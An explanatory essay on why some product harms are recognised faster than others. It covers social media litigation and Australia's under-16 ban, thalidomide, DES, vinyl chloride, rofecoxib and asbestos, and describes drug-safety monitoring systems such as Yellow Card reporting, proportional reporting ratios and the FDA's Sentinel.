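According to a court filing made public in November 2025, Meta, then called Facebook, ran an experiment called Project Mercury with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the results. According to the filing, staff heard that negative media coverage had biased the participants. Meta has said publicly that it ended the project because the method was flawed.

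Expectation could have affected the answers, as it could in Allcott's experiments, but those researchers published their results so that other people could judge them. The flaws in a small study were a reason to repeat it properly, as with Gardner's mice. Lawyers suing Meta made the filing, and they naturally chose the passages that helped their case.

Other documents concern Meta's efforts to attract children. The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) quotes one: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to come back to Instagram as to rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. These documents are good evidence that Meta knew children were using Instagram, but they don't show how it affected them.

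### The verdicts of 2026

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman who had used YouTube from the age of six and Instagram from nine. The jurors decided that the companies had designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous and failed to warn of it (Duffy, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*, 2026). They awarded her $6 million, 70 percent of it from Meta (KIOS, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

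Meta and Google had questioned whether "social media addiction" is a valid diagnosis. They also suggested that alleged abuse by the woman's parents had caused her problems, according to FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026). Meta said that teen mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", and Google said that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies had said they would appeal.

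The verdict is weak evidence about adolescents in general, because a civil jury decides only what is more likely than not, and this one was deciding about a single person. The verdict matters more for what may follow in other cases. Duffy counts more than 1,500 similar ones, and in March hundreds of lawsuits by school districts and states were also pending, with the first trials due later in the year.

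The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case about consumer protection law and the company's failure to protect children from sexual predators. The case has little bearing on whether ordinary social media use causes depression.

### Australia's under-16 rule

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Companies that fail to do so can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, and the government has since moved to double the maximum. Children and parents face no penalty.

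According to the first official figure, reported by Social Media Today, platforms had removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by March. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of these accounts must have been duplicates or out of use.

The country's online safety regulator surveyed 803 children of that age shortly before the rule began and again three months later. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives these results:

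| | Before | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Said most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Had used social media without their parent knowing | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Half of the children who kept an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Sleep, self-esteem, well-being and psychological distress did not change.

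This doesn't show that social media is harmless. If every child who stopped using the platforms had improved by 0.09 standard deviations, as the adults in Allcott's first experiment did, the average for all the children would have risen by only about 0.004. A survey of 803 children is too small to detect that change. The regulator also enforces the rule, so it has some reason to blame the platforms for the poor results, but researchers at Stanford University and other academics reviewed the report.

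Barnes and colleagues, working independently of the regulator, found similar results among 408 adolescents. More than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months. To isolate the law's effect, the researchers compared teenagers just below 16 with teenagers just above it, who should be alike in almost everything except whether the law applies to them. They found no clear difference in use between the two groups.

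The study could easily have missed a moderate effect, because its sample size was chosen to detect a fall in daily use from 90 to 45 percent. The comparison also relies on teenagers close to their sixteenth birthday, and age checks are most likely to mistake those just under 16 for 16-year-olds. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among all the 14- and 15-year-olds but rose from 80 to 89 percent among those over 16, which is at least a hint that the law had some effect.

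Peers are a large part of why teenagers don't obey the social media ban. Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*, found that about 25 percent of 14- and 15-year-olds were obeying it four months after it began. Teenagers said they would obey only if two out of three of their peers did, and they saw those who obeyed as less popular. When so few obey, those who do have a reason to return to social media, and their return makes obeying harder for the rest. Two months later, about 5 percent were obeying. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of an earlier version of the paper, obedience could sustain itself at around 18 percent, so it fell well below the level the researchers' calculation implied.

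Other governments have acted without waiting for better results. Seven countries had restrictions in force by October 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *What Do Australians Think About Social Media Restrictions for Kids?* (2026). Brazil, for example, requires parental consent for accounts of children under 16. The Wire reports that Britain plans a ban for 2027. In Australia, 82 percent of adults favor the country's law, but it also faces a legal challenge. CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges* describes a High Court case in which opponents argue that the ban violates the right to political communication.

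The eSafety Commissioner plans to keep surveying the Australian families until late 2027. Researchers will learn little from those surveys about whether social media harms children unless many more of the children stop using it. Even then, researchers will have to compare them with children abroad, because the whole country will have changed at once.

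## Why are rare, distinctive harms noticed sooner than rises in common ones?

Rare harms can be noticed from fewer cases mostly for a statistical reason: when an outcome hardly ever occurs without the exposure, a few cases are enough to suggest a cause. McBride suspected thalidomide after seeing three affected babies. By contrast, an exposure can cause thousands of extra cases of a common outcome without any doctor noticing. Many teenagers would be depressed or anxious even without social media, so researchers have to look for a modest rise in an already common problem. Some rare harms still take decades to detect because the disease is slow to appear.

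### Could the three babies in Sydney have been a coincidence?

McBride delivered his three babies with phocomelia between 4 May and 8 June 1961. A hospital with 4,000 births a year has about 380 in five weeks. Pakkasjärvi, Syvänen and colleagues (2022), in *Amelia and phocomelia in Finland*, cite a worldwide rate of 0.62 cases of phocomelia per 100,000 births and found 0.74 in Finland. Rounding this up to 1 in 100,000 gives:

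expected cases = 380 × 0.00001 = 0.0038

When the expected number of cases, λ, is this small, the chance of three or more is about λ³ ÷ 6, which here is roughly one in 100 million.

Both inputs are uncertain. Mentiplay's 1950 newspaper article, *Fine Record Established*, put the hospital's births at 6,000 that year. A doctor might also have been just as struck by amelia, the absence of a whole limb, which is about twice as common as phocomelia. With 6,000 births a year and both defects counted, the chance is still only about one in 4 million.

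But people discuss this hospital because the cluster happened there, and a cluster could have appeared in many other places. Suppose the world had 10,000 maternity hospitals of this size. Each has about ten five-week periods a year, which makes about a million periods in a decade. The five weeks can also start on any day, which roughly triples the chance. A cluster of three phocomelia cases would then occur somewhere by coincidence in about 3 percent of decades. If doctors would have been equally alarmed by any of 30 other defects this rare, they should expect about one such chance cluster per decade.

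The cluster was a good reason to investigate, but it did not prove that the babies' malformations had a common cause. All three mothers had taken Distaval, but this was less remarkable than it sounds because, according to the James Lind Library, McBride prescribed it liberally. If a third of his patients took it, the chance that three mothers picked at random had all taken it would be 1 in 27. The case became much stronger when Lenz independently found the same combination in Germany.

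### How many people does it take to detect a rise in a common outcome?

Suppose a product raises the share of people with some condition from 10 to 11 percent. To detect this, investigators compare users with non-users. They usually want an 80 percent chance of finding the rise if it is real (80 percent power), and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if it isn't (the 5 percent significance level). The number of people they need in each group is:

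n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent level and 0.84 to the 80 percent power. With rates of 0.10 and 0.11:

n = 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.0979) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 14,700

In groups of this size, the users would have 147 more cases than the non-users. The study has to be so large because the two groups would typically differ by about 50 cases by chance, even if the product were harmless. A doctor with 300 patients who used the product would see about 33 cases instead of 30, and chance alone can easily change that number by five.

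Now suppose the product again harms one in every 100 users, but the disease it causes has a background rate of 1 in 100,000. Among 300 users, there is an 80 percent chance of at least two cases. About one in 220,000 groups of 300 non-users would have that many. So a doctor with 300 patients who use the product could notice the rare disease, while investigators would need more than 29,000 people to detect the rise in the common one, although both products harm the same share of their users.

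Even a large enough study may not settle whether an exposure caused a rise in a common outcome. A relative risk of 1.1 could easily come from a slight difference in smoking or income between the two groups. In the rare-disease example, the relative risk is about 1,000, and no plausible confounder is that strong.

### A lower average with no identifiable victims

Most children exposed to lead from gasoline did not develop a recognizable disease. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3 percent of children score below 70, a common cutoff for intellectual disability. If every child loses five points, the average falls to 95 and the share scoring below 70 rises to 4.8 percent.

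If lead lowered every child's IQ by five points, the number scoring below 70 in a city with 100,000 children would rise from about 2,300 to about 4,800. A doctor could not identify the additional 2,500, because nobody knows what any of them would have scored without the lead. A child who scores 110 instead of 115 has also lost five points, but that child's parents would have no reason to see a doctor.

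Investigators can detect such a shift with relatively few children if they test all of them. Comparing average scores takes about 140 children per group, while counting only those below 70 takes about 850 at the same power and significance level. Needleman's study, with 58 high-lead and 100 low-lead children, had about an even chance of detecting a real five-point difference. Getting enough children was less difficult than thinking to test those who looked healthy and then finding some with little lead to compare them with.

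### Two rare cancers, heart attacks and breast cancer

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic estrogen that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. In the late 1960s, doctors in Boston treated several women in their teens and early twenties for clear cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina. This cancer is very rare, and most vaginal cancers occur after menopause. One patient's mother suggested that the DES she had taken during pregnancy might be responsible. Arthur Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer then compared eight patients with 32 other women born at about the same time. Seven of the patients' mothers had taken DES during the pregnancy, and none of the other women's mothers had. If the seven exposed women had been distributed at random among the 40, the probability that all seven would be patients was about 1 in 2.3 million. Arizona State University's *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*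 describes their 1971 paper as the first to connect the drug with the cancer.

Manufacturers make the plastic PVC from vinyl chloride gas. In January 1974, B.F. Goodrich announced that three workers at one of its PVC plants had developed angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer of the blood vessels. A fourth case was soon identified. The CDC estimated that only about 25 cases a year occurred in the United States. At that rate, 2,000 workers would be expected to have about 0.002 cases in ten years.

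An Italian researcher, Viola, reported in 1971 that vinyl chloride caused tumors in rats. But Falk and Carter, who worked at the CDC, write that people did not widely accept that it causes cancer until the human cases of 1974. Falk and Steenland write in *Vinyl Chloride and Polyvinyl Chloride* (1998) that tens of thousands of workers had been exposed to a substance that had seemed fairly harmless.

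Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, was a painkiller meant to be gentler on the stomach than older ones. In a trial published in 2000, 0.4 percent of patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen had protected the patients taking it. The trial could not rule this out because no patients took a placebo. A later trial with a placebo group found 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year on rofecoxib and 0.78 on placebo. At those rates, a doctor with 100 patients on rofecoxib would have seen less than one extra event a year. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

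Companies have sold estrogen for the symptoms of menopause since the 1940s. In the late 1970s, after studies linked estrogen alone to cancer of the womb lining, doctors began routinely adding a second hormone, a progestin. The Women's Health Initiative, an American trial, compared this combination with a placebo. Investigators stopped that part of the trial in 2002 because women on the hormones were developing more breast cancer, with 38 cases per 10,000 women a year compared with 30 among those on the placebo. Earlier surveys had also suggested an increase, but their results were open to dispute because women who chose to take hormones were often wealthier and healthier than those who didn't.

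| Product and harm | General sale | Recognition | Recognition lag | Decisive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES and vaginal cancer in daughters | 1947 (for use in pregnancy) | 1971 | 24 years | 8 patients and 32 controls |
| Vinyl chloride and liver angiosarcoma | Early 1930s | 1974 | About 40 years | 3 or 4 workers at one plant |
| Rofecoxib and heart attacks | 1999 | 2004 | 5 years | A trial of about 2,600 patients |
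| Combined hormone therapy and breast cancer | Late 1970s | 2002 | About 25 years | A trial of 16,608 women |

Some of these dates are debatable. A 1997 reanalysis of 51 studies had already found more breast cancer among long-term hormone users, so one could date recognition five years earlier. *Vinyl chloride-associated liver disease* (Berk, Martin and colleagues, 1976) says only that manufacturers had been making PVC for more than 40 years.

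Rofecoxib has by far the shortest lag in the table, even though heart attacks are common. Measured in years, then, the table contradicts the idea that people notice rare harms sooner. One reason is that rofecoxib could cause a heart attack within months or a few years, whereas the first angiosarcoma patients had worked with vinyl chloride for 12 to 28 years before diagnosis. The placebo trial also supplied, by luck, the comparison that doctors lacked, although its main purpose was to test whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel.

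People tend to notice a harm after fewer cases when the outcome is rare. A handful of patients were enough to reveal the harms of DES and vinyl chloride. By the time Merck withdrew rofecoxib, it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, according to a rough estimate by David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues. By comparison, an international registry collected only about 425 cases of the cancer linked to DES in the eleven years after Herbst's paper.

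A fairer comparison is between two diseases caused by the same exposure, and in two such cases investigators noticed the rare disease first. DES also seems to raise the risk of breast cancer in the mothers who took it, by about 40 percent, but investigators did not report this until 1984, thirteen years after the vaginal cancers. Vinyl chloride also causes the most common type of liver cancer, which has many other causes, including alcohol and hepatitis. The World Health Organization's cancer agency accepted that link in 2007, 33 years after the angiosarcomas were reported.

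### Why mesothelioma and phocomelia still took years

Asbestos is an exception, because specialists linked it to lung cancer, a much more common disease, before they linked it to mesothelioma. This is probably partly because asbestos raised the risk of lung cancer so much. Few cases would have been expected among the 113 men in Doll's study, so the excess stood out. Mesothelioma was also harder to recognise than phocomelia, which was obvious at birth. While pathologists doubted that mesothelioma was a separate disease and doctors mistook it for tuberculosis, it could not serve as a sign of harm from asbestos.

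Latency accounts for much of the remaining delay with mesothelioma, because few cases appear in the first twenty years after exposure, however carefully doctors look. When Wagner and his colleagues investigated, 33 patients were enough to make a serious case against asbestos.

The latency of phocomelia was only about eight months, so it cannot explain a delay of several years in detecting the harm. Few women took thalidomide at first, and the early cases were scattered among many doctors, each of whom might see one. Myrtle (2017), in *Ninety years of midwives, mothers and babies in Sydney*, gives an estimate of 20 affected babies in the city, 14 of them born at McBride's hospital. If the 20 had been spread evenly over the city's maternity wards, perhaps no doctor would have seen three in five weeks, as McBride did. He had given Distaval (thalidomide) to all three mothers himself, according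 to NEH's *Sixty Years Ago, a Rash of Mysterious Birth Defects*, an extract from a book by Jennifer Vanderbes. A doctor who prescribed the drug less freely would have harmed fewer children, but might not have linked it to the defects.

A harm is also harder to detect when nearly everyone is exposed to its cause. Suppose an exposure multiplies the risk of a disease by 140, as thalidomide did for limb defects in McBride's hospital. If 1 percent of people are exposed, about 59 of every 100 patients will have been exposed, compared with 1 of every 100 other people. A case-control study would easily detect that difference. If 99 percent of people are exposed, practically all the patients will have been exposed, but so will 99 of every 100 other people. The exposure is just as dangerous, yet groups of 100 would differ by only one person. Leaded gasoline was close to this extreme because almost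 every American child was exposed to it.

A harm is also easier to trace when the person who falls ill is the one who used the product. Doctors noticed thalidomide's nerve damage in adults two years before anyone linked the drug to birth defects, although tingling feet are far less distinctive than missing arms. A patient with tingling feet knows which pills he takes, and his doctor can ask him. A child with missing arms saw a pediatrician who had never treated the mother during her pregnancy. With DES, the daughter might never have heard of the drug, and her mother had to remember a prescription from about twenty years earlier.

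Skin cancer caused by CFCs presents nearly all these difficulties. Skin cancer is common and takes years to develop, and the thinning of the ozone layer exposes whole populations to more ultraviolet light, including people who never owned a refrigerator. Doctors could hardly have traced their patients' cancers to spray cans. Scientists instead detected the hazard by studying the atmosphere.

### Can a handful of cases be trusted?

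Many medical researchers rank case reports, in which a doctor describes one or a few patients, as the weakest kind of evidence. *In Defense of Case Reports and Case Series* (Vandenbroucke, 2001) argues that this ranking was designed for deciding whether a known treatment works. Randomized trials are the best way to do that, but someone must first think of the question to test, and doctors often find such questions through case reports. Vandenbroucke writes that case reports also include an implicit comparison, because the doctor knows roughly what usually happens to such patients. A later study makes that comparison explicit, as Herbst's did with 32 controls.

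Vandenbroucke also cites a review of 47 published reports of suspected side effects, in which 35 (74 percent) were judged "clearly correct" after further investigation. He calls this record amazingly good, though he found no other study that repeated the review. The review covered only reports that journals chose to print, so doctors' suspicions in general are probably right less often.

He adds a "rule of four" from research on workplace hazards. To discover a hazard without a formal study, one doctor or agency has to see about four or more cases within a fairly short time, and the exposure has to multiply the risk by at least four. Goodrich's plant roughly met both conditions. McBride saw only three cases, but the exposure multiplied the risk by far more than four.

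Critics reply that doctors write up strange cases, which are often coincidences. In 1999, J. R. Hoffman wrote in the *Western Journal of Medicine* that ideas from case reports fail "more often than not". *The value of case reports*, a more sympathetic article from 2025, concedes that selective reporting can give unusual cases too much prominence.

In 1888 Paul Ehrlich published the first case of aplastic anemia, a failure of the bone marrow, in a patient who happened to be pregnant. Vandenbroucke describes how doctors then listed pregnancy as a possible cause, a suspicion that lasted a century. But millions of women become pregnant every year, so if pregnancy caused the disease, there should have been many more later reports of the two together.

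Clusters in one place can mislead in a similar way. *Sirenomelia*, a 2026 study, examined 17 babies born in Wales between 1998 and 2016 with a single lower limb, a rare defect. At the European rate of 1 in 100,000, Wales should have had about six. Chance would produce an excess that large about one time in 3,000. But the comparison used 24 registries, and if each tracked 100 defects, there would be 2,400 opportunities for such an excess. The investigators found nothing that the Welsh cases had in common.

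A real excess can also suggest the wrong cause. Before McBride suspected thalidomide, his hospital's medical superintendent, John Newlinds, had noticed that its malformation rate was three times the national average. According to the NEH extract, he and his wife marked the mothers' addresses on a map with colored pins, and kept the map secret because some of the pins clustered around a nuclear reactor. After the Goodrich announcement, investigators in Connecticut looked at five recent cases of liver angiosarcoma from four neighboring towns. CDC's *Angiosarcoma of the Liver* (1974) reports that only two of the patients seemed to have worked with PVC.

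These examples are good reasons to check a cluster before acting on it, but checking often takes little work. Herbst needed 40 women, and McBride needed his patients' case notes. Vandenbroucke accepts that doctors will not spot rises in common diseases unaided, and that detecting them requires organized monitoring. Rofecoxib roughly doubled the rate of heart attacks and similar events, and combined hormone therapy raised the rate of breast cancer by about a quarter. Both increases are well below his rule of four.

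## How late was each harm recognized, and what kind of monitoring caught it?

Specialists took about five years to recognize that thalidomide causes birth defects. They took 51 to 86 years for the three asbestos diseases, 57 for CFCs and 68 for leaded gasoline, and they still disagree about social media. Doctors, inspectors and scientists caught these harms, often using records kept for other reasons. No system designed to look for unknown harms caught any of them. The main systems of this kind came after thalidomide, and most cover only medicines.

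In the table, lags are in years, and a negative response lag means that the restriction came before recognition.

| Product and harm | General sale | Early warning | Recognition | Main restriction | Recognition lag | Response lag | Who or what caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide: birth defects | 1957 | 1961 | 1962 | 1961 | 5 | −1 | Two doctors who saw a rare defect |
| Asbestos: asbestosis | 1879 | 1898 | 1930 | 1999 | 51 | 69 | Factory inspectors |
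| Asbestos: lung cancer | 1879 | About 1935 | 1955 | 1999 | 76 | 44 | Official death records and a factory's staff records |
| Asbestos: mesothelioma | 1879 | 1960 | 1965 | 1999 | 86 | 34 | A pathologist and a hospital doctor, then union and hospital records |
| Leaded gasoline: children's IQ | 1923 | 1922 | 1991 | 1986 | 68 | −5 | Lead in milk teeth and a national blood survey |
| CFCs: ozone loss | 1931 | 1974 | 1988 | 1996 | 57 | 8 | A chemical calculation, then a long-running Antarctic station |
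| Social media: adolescent mental health | 2006 | 2011 | Unsettled | 2025 (Australia) | 20 so far, if the harm is real | None yet | Surveys, experiments and leaked documents, none of them decisive |

### The choice behind each date

Most of these dates could reasonably be several years earlier or later. For thalidomide, the sale date is when Contergan went on sale, the warning date is when McBride warned his hospital, and the recognition date is the year the epidemic ended.

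For asbestos, the date of first sale is the start of mining in Canada. The recognition date for lung cancer is the year of Doll's study, although Ozonoff would put it at 1949. For mesothelioma, it is the year of the first study with a comparison group, although the European Environment Agency uses 1960. The restriction date is the year Britain banned white asbestos, the last type still in use there. Using the British dust rules of 1931 instead would give a response lag of one year for asbestosis, but the authorities hardly ever enforced those rules.

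Recognition of the harm is hardest to date for leaded gasoline. In a 1922 letter, Clark warned about lead dust in streets but did not mention children's intelligence. Needleman's 1979 study was too small to persuade most specialists, so the table uses 1991, when American health authorities lowered their level of concern to 10 µg/dL. For the restriction, the table uses the American limit of 1986, though other countries took up to 35 years longer.

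CFC production began in 1931. The European Environment Agency dates the early warning to 1974, but concedes that some people may think important earlier clues were missed. In 1988 an international panel of scientists reviewed evidence from flights over Antarctica and blamed CFCs for the ozone hole. Developed countries stopped nearly all production in 1996, which is a better date for effective action than the 1987 treaty because the treaty's original cuts were too small.

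Facebook opened to anyone over 13 in 2006, and the American Academy of Pediatrics warned of "Facebook depression" in 2011. Australia restricts social media for under-16s, although the harm has not been recognized.

### How much of the delay was ignorance?

Each recognition lag consists of the years before anyone raised the possibility of harm and the years it then took to persuade specialists. For mesothelioma, 81 of the 86 years came before the first warning, and for CFCs, 43 of the 57 did. The first warning about leaded gasoline came before it went on sale, so people could have investigated the harm throughout the 68-year lag.

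Even the delay before each warning was only partly due to honest ignorance. One London hospital had been accumulating mesothelioma cases in its files since 1917, and nobody tested thalidomide on pregnant animals before it went on sale. The delay was most excusable for CFCs, because the relevant chemistry was unknown for most of the years before the warning.

Scientists spent much of the 14 years after the warning about CFCs testing it, and for several of those years the ozone loss was too small to measure reliably. By contrast, hardly anyone examined asbestos workers in the three decades after Deane's report. With lead, Kehoe's poor choice of comparison groups and the industry's control of research reinforced each other.

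Denial is easiest to document where a company contradicted its own files. In 1959, Grünenthal told Voss that it had heard of no nerve damage from thalidomide, although its files contained reports of it. The company kept selling the drug without a prescription until 1961.

The response lags begin, by definition, when specialists already agree, so ignorance cannot explain them. The European Environment Agency preface suggests that they can be so long partly because prevention usually has tangible, near-term costs that clearly fall on particular people, whereas the harm from doing nothing comes later and falls on people who are harder to identify. With asbestos, for example, a factory owner knew what ventilation would cost, but nobody could name the workers who would fall ill thirty years later.

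### Records kept for other purposes

Doctors caught thalidomide's harms and mesothelioma because a few patients were enough to raise suspicion. Factory inspectors like Deane had the advantage of seeing the dust and the people breathing it in the same room, while a doctor saw one patient with a cough.

The other harms could be detected only with measurements or lists, and it mattered that some of these already existed. The insulation workers' union recorded when its members joined and died as part of running the union. Staff at Halley Bay measured ozone to study how the atmosphere circulates, long before anyone suspected CFCs. The American blood survey was part of a general study of the nation's health. Someone who starts measuring only after a suspicion arises does not know what was normal before. If Halley's record had begun in 1982, its October values of about 200 DU might have seemed typical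 of Antarctica. Old records also help only if someone examines them, as Shanklin and Selikoff did.

### Leaks and lawsuits

Leaked documents and lawsuits mostly reveal what a company knew about a harm that outsiders already suspect. A court can order a company to hand over papers it would never publish. Lawyers obtained the asbestos industry's 1935 letters this way, about forty years after executives wrote them. The results of Meta's Project Mercury came out in a court filing after about five years. Haugen's leak was quicker, making Facebook's 2019 slide about teenage girls public by 2021.

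Neither leaks nor lawsuits are dependable. A leak needs an employee willing to risk their career. A lawsuit usually needs an injured person who already suspects the cause, so lawsuits work poorly for subtle harms such as a child's loss of five IQ points. They can still shorten the response lag by making delay expensive, and they can show that a company misled its regulator. *Why are there deadly drugs?*, an article on drug regulation, refers to documented incidents in which companies disguised the nature of reactions they reported to the authorities.

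### Voluntary reporting of side effects

After thalidomide, governments demanded more evidence before a drug went on sale and began collecting reports of suspected harm afterward. Tantibanchachai writes that a 1962 US law required investigators to record who received an experimental drug, which nobody had had to do for Merrell's 20,000 patients.

Britain set up the Yellow Card scheme in 1964. Doctors and other health workers voluntarily report suspected side effects, without having to prove that the drug caused them. Patients have been able to report since 2005. Cave, chief safety officer of the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, gives a figure of around 60,000 reports in an average year in *‘The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated’*. MHRA staff assess whether each event might have happened without the drug. Such a scheme addresses a problem from 1961, when McBride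 and Lenz were seeing the same defect on opposite sides of the world without knowing about each other.

The World Health Organization began an international drug-monitoring program in 1968. According to *WHODrug*, an article on the organization's dictionary of medicines, the program grew from 10 countries to 165 by 2019, and all of them can search its shared database, VigiBase. The FDA has been processing about 6 million adverse event reports a year, covering vaccines, medical devices, cosmetics and pet food as well as drugs. It kept these reports in seven databases until 11 March 2026, when it launched a single system to replace all seven.

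Cave's example of a success is a warning about warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. A small number of patients reported calciphylaxis, a rare disease that causes wounds that do not heal. The MHRA investigated and added a warning to the product information. Voluntary reporting suits this kind of harm because the disease is rare and doctors notice it. But the British warning came in 2016, and doctors had been prescribing warfarin since the 1950s.

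### The proportional reporting ratio

A regulator with a million reports of suspected side effects needs a way to decide which to examine first. It often doesn't know how many people took each drug, so it can't calculate a rate of side effects. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) proposed comparing the share of a drug's reports that name a particular event with the same share for other drugs. The PRR is the first share divided by the second.

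Suppose a regulator has 500 reports on a drug, and 20 of them name a severe skin reaction. Among 1,000,000 reports on all other drugs, 1,000 name it:

PRR = (20 ÷ 500) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 1,000,000) = 0.04 ÷ 0.001 = 40

If the drug were like the others, 500 reports would include about half a report of the reaction instead of 20. That is a good reason to investigate, but it does not mean the drug multiplies the risk by 40. If the drug also upset people's stomachs and this led to another 1,500 reports, the same 20 would be 1 percent of the total and the PRR would fall to 10, even though the skin reaction would be just as dangerous as before.

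Evans and colleagues counted a result as a signal if there were at least three cases, the PRR was at least 2, and a statistical test showed that chance was an unlikely explanation. They applied these criteria to 15 new drugs with many Yellow Card reports and found 481 signals. Of these, 70 percent were known side effects and 13 percent were probably due to the patient's disease. The remaining 17 percent, or about 80 signals, needed further evaluation. Finding so many known side effects is some evidence that the method works, although doctors may report a side effect more readily once they have read about it.

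The method works poorly for common outcomes. Suppose 100,000 people take the drug, and it causes 40 severe skin reactions and raises the number of heart attacks from 1,000 to 1,500. Doctors recognize the skin reaction as a likely side effect and report half of the cases, which gives the 20 reports above. They see nothing unusual in an older patient having a heart attack, so they report only 1 percent of those, or 15, which is 3 percent of the drug's 500 reports. If heart attacks also make up 3 percent of the reports on other drugs, the PRR is 1, and the regulator would miss the 500 extra heart attacks while investigating the 40 skin reactions.

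Something like this may have happened with rofecoxib, which Merck withdrew in September 2004. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, searched VigiBase and found no report from before late 2003 linking the drug to an acute heart attack. A statistic similar to the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) crossed the warning threshold only in the last quarter of 2004. About 93 percent of the 2,422 heart attacks eventually reported happened before the withdrawal, but the reports came after the publicity.

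The failure may have been less complete than this suggests. The search terms that Patadia and colleagues list include "acute myocardial infarction" but not "myocardial infarction", a more general term for a heart attack. Another analysis, *Reverse translation of adverse event reports paves the way*, found that heart attacks made up a large proportion of the reports on rofecoxib from its introduction in 1999, and that physicians filed most of the early ones. After the first big trial appeared, physicians' reports stayed level while lawyers' reports grew substantially. Lawsuits can therefore make a reporting system appear to detect a harm that is already known.

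### How much goes unreported

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, compared voluntary reports with intensive searches for side effects in 37 studies from 12 countries. The median study found that 94 percent of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 percent. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85 percent. Each report would represent about 6 cases if 82 percent went unreported, about 17 at 94 percent, and 50 at 98 percent, so nobody can work out the number of people harmed from the number of reports.

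More recent figures vary just as much. *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals* gives a British estimate that people report about 10 percent of serious reactions and 2 to 4 percent of non-serious ones. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which 4 percent of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national program. Low reporting is not inevitable, since the same paper cites an Australian hospital where staff had reported 72 percent of 81 severe skin reactions.

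Under-reporting can distort the PRR because doctors report a larger fraction of some reactions than of others. If they reported the same fraction of everything, both shares would stay the same. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders*, compared Yellow Cards with English hospital records for 20 types of reaction. Some types had no Yellow Cards, while others had up to 30 percent more Yellow Cards than hospital episodes. The hospital records must therefore have missed cases too.

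### Registries of birth defects and cancers

A registry is meant to count every case of a disease in a defined population, whether or not anyone suspects a cause. It provides the background rate that individual doctors lack. West Germany had nearly a million births a year around 1960, so at the worldwide rate about six babies a year would have had phocomelia. A national registry would probably have shown a sharp rise well before 1961.

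Many countries started birth defect registries after thalidomide. Some also record which drugs the mothers took, so researchers can do case-control studies quickly. In 1982 Elisabeth Robert, who worked with a registry in Lyon, found that unusually many mothers of babies with spina bifida had taken valproate, an epilepsy drug. She compared them with mothers of babies with other defects, who had the same reason to try to remember what they had taken.

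Cancer registries are older, and researchers can match them with lists of workers to find out who became ill. But they can detect a hazard from a registry only after people have developed cancer, which usually takes decades after exposure to asbestos.

### Searching health records

Insurers and clinics record heart attacks whether or not anyone blames a drug, so these records avoid the main weakness of voluntary reporting. A 2007 law required the FDA to build a system that uses them, and the result, Sentinel, fully launched in 2016. According to Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025), each insurer converts its data into a common format and keeps it. The center sends every insurer the same program to run on its own data, then combines the summary results they send back. Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel* says that new data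 are currently being added for about 138.7 million people.

Sentinel also links 11.8 million births to the mothers' records, so it can compare a mother's prescriptions with her child's diagnoses. In 1961 a pediatrician had to ask the mother what she had taken months before. Sentinel would still have missed drugs taken without a prescription, such as the leftover sleeping pill that a relative handed out after a funeral.

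Most Sentinel studies start from a specific suspicion. In one recent success, a published case report described an infant who developed dangerously low blood sugar while taking nadolol, a beta-blocker, for a growth of blood vessels. The FDA used Sentinel to measure how often this happened to children on such drugs, then approved a new warning on the drugs' labels. Since 2022 the FDA has also run open-ended searches for unusual increases, without a prior suspicion. According to the Sentinel Operations Center, these searches have produced two statistically significant alerts, and the FDA closed both without a full evaluation.

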